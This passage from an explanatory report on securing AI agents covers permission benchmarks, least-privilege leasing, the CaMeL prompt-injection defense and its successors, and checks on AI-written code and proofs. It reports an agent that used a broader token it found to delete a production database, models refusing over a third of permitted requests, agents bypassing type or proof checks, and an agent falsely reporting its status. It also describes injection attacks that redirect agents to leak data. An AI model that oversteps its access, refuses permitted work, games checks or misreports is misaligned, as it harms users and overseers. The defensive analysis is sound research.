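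*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what PocketOS could have gained from better instructions and from narrower permissions. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair differ in one fact, which makes the same action right in one and wrong in the other.

In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and carry out the tasks in it, which include sending a client's contact list to a member of staff. In one version, a label above the memo identifies its author as a verified colleague, so the agent should send the list. In the other, the label identifies the author as an unverified outsider, so the agent should not send it. Other pairs change what the user is allowed to do. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always obeying and always refusing both score zero.

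Siu and colleagues ran ten models with different amounts of help. The middle column of the table is partly calculated from their other figures.

| What the model had | Both halves right | Did the action in both halves | Failed to do the permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authors or permissions | 5.8% | 55% | 39% |
| Labels, a list of permissions, and instructions to follow them | 49% | 14% | 37% |
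| The same, plus software that blocks every forbidden call | 63% | 0% | 37% |

Without the labels and the list, the two halves look the same to the model, so it can pass only by luck. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source agent systems, including the widely used OpenClaw, and found that all of them leave the model in about this position. None of them checks a tool call against the permissions of the user who asked for it.

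Written information and instructions reduced the share of pairs in which models did both the permitted and the forbidden action from 55% to 14%. That is a useful improvement for a chatbot, but a company would not accept access controls that failed this often. The figure for blocking software is zero only because Siu and colleagues assumed a perfect block. Real software would need a way to tell which actions are forbidden. It could look up a user's permissions in a list, but for the memo it would have to trace which text had led to the call, and an ordinary access list cannot do that.

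The last column shows that models failed more than a third of the permitted requests. Blocking software cannot make an agent carry out a request it has declined. When models gave a reason, the most common one was that the material was sensitive, for example personnel data, even if the user had a right to it. Reliable enforcement might help indirectly, because developers who trust it can make the model less cautious.

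Precise instructions can work well when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Zhang and colleagues compared five kinds of written instruction and found that an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced unnecessary calls without causing the models to miss necessary ones. But somebody has to know the right list beforehand. Once a developer has the list, the harness can also enforce it with little extra work by blocking every other tool.

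### Tasks that change midway

A list of permissions that is right at the start of a task may be wrong ten minutes later. Suppose the agent finds that everyone can meet on Friday, but the usual room is taken. It now needs permission to book another room, which "move Thursday's meeting" didn't cover. The agent can ask the user, give up, or look for another way to get access. PocketOS's agent was in a similar position when it encountered the mismatched credential, and it found a token that gave it access.

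Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a website where programmers store code in projects called repositories. One common type of token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarize the open problems in one repository. But if the user then asks it to fix the code, it also needs permission to make changes.

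Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each lease ends automatically and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. While planning, the agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use, so it can choose a method that uses less or return a permission early. They suggest a basic weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access.

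The price of a permission also rises as the agent gets closer to holding a dangerous combination. For example, an agent that can read text from strangers, access private data, and send information out or change something can be tricked into leaking that data. If *f* is the fraction of the combination that the agent already has, the price is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *f*). The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses to grant the third. Returning a permission does not reset the count, because the agent may still retain what it read. Sub-agents inherit the count.

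This rule would be very strict if applied to the sale of Matt Robb's keyboard. An agent arranging a pickup needs to read buyers' messages, know the seller's address and send replies, and the rule forbids combining all three. Robb would have had to send the address himself.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work. An agent does not automatically conserve its budget, so developers would have to train or instruct it to do so. Somebody must also set the prices and limits, and households lack the security teams that do this for companies. The guarantees cover only credentials that the system knows about, so they would not have covered the token in PocketOS's file. Narrow permissions are of little use to a company whose agent can find an unlimited token on the same disk.

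Every method that starts with narrow permissions has to handle requests for more. If an agent handles ten tasks a day and 21% of them lack a permission, as in Noyan's test, its user will face about two requests a day. With Haiku's 11%, the user would face about one. Both are far fewer than the 40 prompts a day in the earlier example, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem. But these are also the harder cases, in which a program trained to predict what the task needs has already withheld the permission, and the user has to judge whether the program or the agent is right.

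The elastic system would put off this question by letting the agent borrow within its budget. When the budget runs out, the system would send the owner one combined request. The owner would benefit from fewer interruptions but would have to consider more at once.

### Expiring credentials

The token that PocketOS's agent found still worked because it was long-lived. An expiring token stops working after a set time, even if nobody cancels it. Suppose Crane changed web addresses once a month and needed a token for 15 minutes each time. Tokens that expired after 15 minutes would have been valid for a total of three hours a year, compared with 8,760 hours for a permanent one. An agent that found an old token at a random moment would have had about one chance in 2,900 of being able to use it.

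An attack on Railway itself in October 2026 showed why leftover credentials are dangerous even when no agent misuses them. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that an intruder obtained and decrypted customers' stored variables in at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Developers often keep database passwords and keys to other services in these variables. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that Railway canceled API and project tokens created before the attack, and that some developers noticed unexpected use of their accounts with AI companies.

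Datta, who works for the database company Prisma, explains that anyone with a Prisma database password can read and change the whole database. Customers can't restrict the password to certain tables or make it read-only, and creating a new password does not disable the old one. A service may therefore not offer the narrow, temporary credential that a careful user wants to give an agent.

Token expiry does not prevent mistakes during a task. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a 15-minute token would have lasted long enough to carry it out. Only a narrower scope can prevent misuse while the token is valid.

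Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service that combines both limits. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent gets short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, and no token is stored on disk. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, and the new connection does not remove old tokens from the user's files, so Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

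### Delayed deletion and undo

Limits on permissions are meant to prevent wrong actions. A service can also make actions reversible, which helps even if nobody foresaw the mistake. After the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. In a simplified example of the code, Abdelwahab shows how the software responds to a deletion request by scheduling the deletion for later. The customer can cancel until then.

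With this delay, Crane could have reversed the command within minutes, even if the same agent had sent it with the same token. His customers would probably have had their bookings on Saturday morning. The delay requires no judgment about whether the agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its authority or fell for a trick.

Delaying deletions only helps if somebody notices in time. PocketOS's agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed almost immediately because a live service had stopped working. A company that was closed for the weekend, or that had lost an archive it opens once a year, could easily miss the deadline. Messaging the owner whenever an agent schedules a deletion would help, if such messages are rare enough for people to read them.

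Customers can return a database to an earlier state after mistakes that don't delete a whole volume. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a command that restores a database to a chosen moment, such as 30 minutes earlier. The command puts the restored version in a separate service and leaves the current one unchanged. This is a sensible precaution, since an agent trying to repair its own error might choose the wrong moment, and overwriting the current database would then cause a second loss.

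The agent must not be able to remove the means of recovery. Crane lost access to his backups because one command applied to both the data and the copies. An agent trying to free up storage may delete the data, cancel the delay and erase the backups in succession if its credential allows it. The safest arrangement is to keep at least one copy under a credential the agent cannot reach and to test regularly that the copy works, as Grigorev now does.

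Messages are harder to reverse, though a service can delay sending them for a few minutes. Even calendar changes are only partly reversible. If the agent moves the wrong meeting, the user can restore the old time with one click, but a guest who saw the change may already have canceled a train ticket.

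## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Someone can still trick an agent with narrow permissions into misusing them. For example, an agent that answers email must read messages from strangers and send replies, so a stranger could write a message that deceives it. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that assumes some deceptive text will fool a model and limits what the agent can then do.

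### Why prompt injection persists

A language model receives its user's request and text written by strangers as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A developer can add labels to show where a web page begins, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to respect them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a pancake recipe, and the recipe's author has added a line asking AI programs to answer in rhyme. The agent may return a rhyming summary because it mistook that line for a request from its user. The rhyme is harmless, but a request to forward the user's mail would reach the agent in the same way.

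Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a careless program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the text changes what the command does. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Willison writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model obey one category of text while treating another only as material to work on.

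Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way to borrow authority. The attacker has no access to the user's accounts, but the agent does. The possible damage therefore depends on what the agent can do at that moment, however clever the injected text is.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. An example request is "send Bob the document he asked for in his last email".

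1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside data. It writes a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
email    = get_last_email(sender = "Bob")
title    = extract("title of the document he wants", email)
address  = extract("Bob's email address", email)
document = find_file(title)
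send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program line by line, fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. For the two "extract" lines, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps a record for every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the record lists the value's sources and the people who may read it. The title and the address both come from the email, so the interpreter treats both as untrusted.
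5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies a tool call on the basis of these records. A policy for email might require that the user already trusts the address and that its owner may read the document. If either condition fails, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

Willison's original design had the two models but not the records or the policies. The CaMeL paper points out that, in that design, an attacker could make the quarantined model return a false address, and the program would send the document there.

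Now suppose Bob's email quotes a message in which a stranger has hidden instructions. The table shows how CaMeL would handle four such instructions under the policy above.

| What the hidden text calls for | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forwarding the whole inbox to the stranger | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| Using the stranger's address as Bob's | The interpreter blocks the message or asks the user, who has never trusted this address |
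| Sending Bob a salary list that he may not read | The interpreter blocks the message or asks the user, because Bob is not among the list's readers |
| Sending Bob an old price list that he may read | Bob receives the wrong document |

Sending the price list breaks no rule, since Bob is a trusted recipient and is allowed to read it. Whenever the interpreter asks the user for approval, the protection depends on the user's answer and so has all the weaknesses of permission prompts.

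### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. Pairing tasks with goals gives 949 cases in which an agent encounters hidden instructions during a task.

The CaMeL paper said that its approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Other researchers have since rerun CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. *Kairos* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) report tests with other models, the second on banking tasks only. In the table, "tasks completed" refers to tasks with no attack present.

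| Test | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | None | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| | CaMeL with policies | 0.14% | 24.9% |
| *Kairos*, one agent | None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| | CaMeL with policies | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, two models combined | CaMeL without policies | 0.8% | 68.8% |
| | CaMeL with policies | 0% | 37.5% |

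CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) found similar results, with none of 629 attacks succeeding and 29 of 97 tasks completed. All four papers present a competing defense, so the researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own systems. The drop in completed tasks is still large, and it has at least two causes.

One difficulty is that CaMeL's planning model must write a program for data it cannot see. An ordinary agent can open a file and adapt to its layout, but the planning model has to guess the layout in advance. For eight of the 15 models Xu and colleagues tested, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, even after up to ten repair attempts.

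CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL without policies reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The other cause is the policies, which cut completed tasks in the banking test from about 69% to 37.5% when switched on. Successful attacks fell only from 5 in 622 runs to none in 588. The policies seem to add little protection here because the planning step had already defeated most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. For example, a user who wants a summary of recent transactions gets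 a program with no payment step, so hidden text cannot trigger a payment.

This probably understates how much the policies help. AgentDojo is older than CaMeL, and its standard attacks were not written to exploit CaMeL's programs. An attacker who knew the design would target values such as Bob's address, which only the policies protect.

CaMeL also uses more tokens and takes longer to run. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that it took roughly ten to a hundred times as long. A user might accept that delay for a bank transfer but not for a question about tomorrow's calendar.

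### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that text the agent reads during a task cannot add a tool call or a branch to the program. The text may still influence which existing branches the interpreter follows. With policies switched on, CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter refuses any call that violates them. Neither guarantee depends on a model recognizing an attack, so better wording does not help the attacker.

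Both depend on the interpreter working correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL's interpreter treated the result as trusted. The paper treats such behavior as a bug and presents a new interpreter with a computer-checked proof to rule it out.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the content passing through a permitted channel is correct. Bob can receive the wrong document, and a summary can contain a lie that the attacker planted. CaMeL also does not check whether the planning model picked the Bob the user meant.

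Some tasks also cannot be planned before the agent has read anything. If the request is "do whatever Bob asks in his email", the user has handed the choice of actions to the email. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original tests was of this kind. The user told the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had changed the file. The CaMeL researchers placed this case outside what their design is meant to prevent. (The other success was a technicality, in which the agent quoted a hotel review and the benchmark counted the quoted words as an attack.)

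In a later test, a user asked an agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a step for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which steps ran. With the policies off, this let the attacker control the agent again through the file.

Finally, somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble thinking through such rules. A policy that allowed Matt Robb's address to go only to buyers he had accepted could have stopped Muse's message, but Meta would have had to write that policy for him.

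### Resistant models and detectors

Most developers rely instead on training models to resist injection. The model learns from many examples to put its user's instructions above those in a page or file. The user loses no functions, and the training has improved a great deal. On Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, with no other defense, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

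The companies' own reports from autumn 2026 are also fairly encouraging. OpenAI reported in October that 2.87% of injections placed in outside content succeeded against GPT-6 Sol (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. In Trajectory Labs' July tests, described earlier, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer. Each test used different attacks, so these rates do not show which company's models are safest.

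The case for CaMeL is weaker with the strongest models, because it prevents at most one or two attacks in a hundred on this benchmark and may make the agent fail more than ten additional tasks in a hundred. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that in large tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model tested.

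Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. At 0.09%, that rises to about 770 attempts, still few emails for a spammer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist a near copy, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Repeated attempts do not weaken CaMeL's guarantee.

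Detectors, which scan incoming text for signs of an attack, have the same weakness, and testers who keep rewording their attacks generally find some that get through. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. That standard suits an agent that can empty a bank account, though it is too strict for one that can only draft a shopping list. Surapani and colleagues add that even a perfect detector would show only whether hostile text is present, not whether the user had authorized the action. They recommend using detectors and training to reduce the number of deceived agents, and firm limits to contain those that are deceived anyway.

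### Systems that build on CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and it can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, Julie. One agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction. The main agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. That model then wrote a program that sent the applicants' data to both Julie and an outside address.

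The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further three percentage points or so.

*The LLMbda Calculus* presents Randori, an agent meant to recover tasks that CaMeL fails to complete. Randori first tests its program on invented data, so it can fix errors before any real text reaches it. Its planning model can also declare a particular untrusted value acceptable, such as an account number from a bill that the user wants to pay. This relies on the model's judgment, but the model decides before an attacker can influence it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as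 CaMeL with policies. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models, and in both the user had told the agent to pay according to a file that the attacker had altered.

CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. If a rule allows mail only to trusted addresses, CaMeLoT could reject the program for Bob's document because the address comes from the quarantined model. It would then send the planning model a description of the problem, and the planning model might take the address from the user's contacts instead. The check can reject safe programs because it must account for every path a program might take.

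CapLite, built by Xu and colleagues, is simpler and stricter. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything, and ordinary code allows an action only if its decisive details, such as the recipient or amount, appear in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. For Bob's document, it would have to ask the user to confirm the address, because the address is not in the request.

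Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way. A policy can refer to an email's recipient, but a click may open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write programs that anticipate what the screen might show. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. Attackers could not add steps, but they could exploit existing ones. Nearly every program included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click on it and open a malicious site.

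### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took a blunter approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that removes many of the functions an attacker could use. OpenAI first offered it to organizations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting turns off or limits live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, live connections to other services, and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, because reading a copy sends no request outside OpenAI's network. With live access, an attacker could hide private data in the address of a page and collect it when ChatGPT tried to open that page.

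Lockdown Mode is for people such as executives and security staff, and OpenAI says most users do not need it. It removes much more functionality than CaMeL does. A user in Lockdown Mode could upload Bob's email and ask which document Bob wants, but would then have to find and send it themselves.

Lockdown Mode is meant to prevent the final step of an attack, in which private data leaves, but it does not stop injections from reaching the model. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's help page, which warns that hidden text in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still affect an answer's accuracy. Willison approves of the setting because it restricts one of the three kinds of access that, as noted earlier, together let an attacker steal data.

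The same trade appears in a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organizations. They recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, according to Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Companies often cannot give up that much capability, so OpenAI lets their administrators choose which apps and app actions remain available in Lockdown Mode. If an administrator allows an app to send email, employees regain a useful tool, but attackers may be able to use it to get data out.

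## Checking code, documents and proofs that agents write

Limits on an agent's actions do not show whether the work it delivers is good. Even CaMeL lets an agent send a trusted reader a summary that contains a lie. Somebody has to check the work itself, but agents now write much faster than people can read.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its staff labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

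Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer's load had roughly doubled, so the company turned to automatic review.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

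*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend across 224 organizations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as reviewers had written in early 2024. The rate for code with no trace of AI fell almost as far, to 46%, so the drop is probably due to reviewers having less time for everything rather than to AI-assisted code being cleaner.

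Despite the faster pace at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already in the product, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

But a programmer reverts a change only after someone notices a fault and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 are faulty, and people notice 40% of the faults:

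50 × 40% = 20 reverts, or 2% of 1,000 changes

The company then doubles its output and reviews it less carefully. Of 2,000 changes, 160 are faulty, and people notice 25% of the faults:

160 × 25% = 40 reverts, or 2% of 2,000 changes

The revert rate is the same, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 30 a month to 120. There is no evidence that this happened at the real company, though He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

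AI tools also increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. The number of commits (saved batches of related changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (versions packaged for use) by only 30%.

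Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, extra AI output could not replace any human effort, so 0.25 means it replaces little. They also find more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the total use of new apps. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

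A company that wants more releases can therefore gain a lot by cutting human review. Whether that is safe depends on what replaces it.

### Tests and type checks

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. A test for the shop's website with the wrong delivery dates might place an order on a Friday and check that the site gives Tuesday as the delivery date. The test takes a fraction of a second, and a programmer can repeat it after every change.

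A test covers only the cases that somebody thought of. A shop's website might pass a test for an ordinary Friday and still promise a delivery on Christmas Day. GitHub's *The executive's guide* calls tests necessary but not sufficient, and leaves it to engineers to keep them comprehensive as the code changes. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can enter both. An agent that wrongly believes the shop delivers on Saturdays will write a test that expects a Saturday delivery, and its faulty code will pass.

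A type checker examines code without running it, to confirm that each part of the program receives the right kind of data, such as a date and not a name. It can check code that no test reaches, but it doesn't detect whether the date itself is wrong. Programmers can also bypass it. In TypeScript, a common language for websites, the label "any" makes the checker accept any kind of data. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, compares this to Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, where the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. An agent trying to clear error messages could use either shortcut, so a reviewer should search for both.

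### A reviewer trained to find faults

An AI reviewer can find faults that nobody wrote a test for. It examines the finished change, while the reviewer in auto mode judges single actions. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex. This reviewer can read the whole project and run the code, while many earlier ones saw only the changed lines. OpenAI found that this access helped the model catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

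OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore or switch off a noisy tool. Its reasoning fits in one formula. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is correct, *S* the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of having a person verify it, and *F* the damage from a false alarm. The expected value of reporting the finding is

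*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose a correct finding saves 60 minutes of later repairs, verification takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. If a finding has probability *p* of being correct, reporting it saves an average of 70*p* − 15 minutes, so the reviewer should report anything with more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If the possible fault is a security hole and catching it would save 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.25%. A reviewer that stays quiet about unlikely minor faults should therefore still report a very small chance of a disaster. OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance between catching faults and avoiding false alarms through written instructions.

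The result is different for users who cannot read code. A shop owner might have to pay a programmer for an hour to verify a finding. With *V* at 60 minutes, the value of reporting it is 70*p* − 70, which is negative unless the finding is certain to be correct. An ordinary fault is therefore not worth reporting to this user, though a programmer would welcome the same report. The reviewer would do better to send the finding back to the agent and have it fix the fault or show that there isn't one.

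OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages show that programmers find the comments useful, although authors can ignore a correct comment or make a needless change in response to a wrong one. The percentages don't measure the share of faults that the reviewer misses. Measuring that would require a list of all the faults, including those that neither people nor the reviewer had found.

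When OpenAI tested the reviewer on already known faults, it found a consistently larger share of those in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. As in auto mode, the reviewer may miss the same faults as the writer, although faults in AI-written code may also be harder to find.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on AI reviewers a serious risk because teams could take a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. This protects them from false alarms but not from faults the AI misses, which produce no comment to check.

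Researchers disagree about whether checking code is easier than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it can be, because a reviewer needs only one good counterexample to show that a change is wrong. Their reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that it is now harder to verify that an agent's code matches its user's intent than to produce the code. The two claims concern different faults. A reviewer can show that a shop's website crashes without knowing what the owner wanted, but it has to know when the shop delivers to find out that the site promises the wrong delivery times.

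### Comparing claims with their sources

Documents have no tests to run, but a reader can check some of their claims against the sources they cite. This works well for court filings, because their sources are mostly public records. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Most of these decisions involve people who represent themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

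The count comes from a database created by the researcher Damien Charlotin. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes the database as covering fake citations and other invented content. Like a count of reverts, it includes only what someone noticed, so it omits false citations that both the judge and the other side overlooked.

Checking a citation takes several steps, and software is much better at some than at others.

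| What to find out | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Whether the case exists | Software looks it up in court records |
| Whether the quoted words appear in the decision | Software searches the text |
| Whether the decision supports the claim | Someone who understands the law reads the passage in context |
| Whether the argument helps the client | A lawyer compares it with the client's aims and the rest of the case |

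Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that builds free tools for checking citations against court records. She warns that AI's mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Looking up the citations would catch a fake case at once but could miss a harmful argument, because every citation in it may be accurate.

A Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how a document can pass easy checks and still be false. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that searched for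 false quotations would have found fewer problems in the new brief, even though the brief still misled the court about the same decisions.

### Comparing the result with the request

When an agent's work changes something in the world, a program can compare the final state with the request. Suppose a user asks for a table for four at 7 p.m. on Saturday, and the agent reports that it has booked one. The program should ignore this report, look up the reservation in the restaurant's own system, and compare the date, time and number of guests with the request. An agent's message is poor evidence of what has happened. Muse, for example, told a buyer "Yep I'm here!" when nobody was there.

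The program also has to check for changes the user did not request. An agent might have booked the right table but also canceled the user's reservation for Sunday, or tried twice and left a second booking at another restaurant. To catch these changes, the program would need a record of all the user's reservations before and after the task.

A result can match the request perfectly and still be wrong, because the program can't check details that the request leaves out. The restaurant may have two branches, and the agent may have chosen the one across town. The user may have wanted a quiet place to discuss a divorce.

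### Seventeen million lines that nobody read in full

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading it would take a person almost 12 years. The next day, the experts who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

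They could do so because a computer checks every step of a Lean proof. The statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) and results already proved. This check does not require understanding why the proof works. If a necessary step anywhere in the 17 million lines is invalid, the kernel rejects the proof.

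Length is therefore much less of an obstacle for a computer than for a reader. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written in the usual way by a person. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. It was far easier to read than the Lean proof, but readers had to look for its mistakes themselves.

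Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI has greatly widened the gap between how fast proofs can be written and how fast people can read them, but the software that checks formal proofs could keep up.

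Before trusting a Lean proof, particularly one by an AI, someone has to establish four things. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard set them out eight days before Alpöge's announcement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement means the same as the theorem that people care about.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one.
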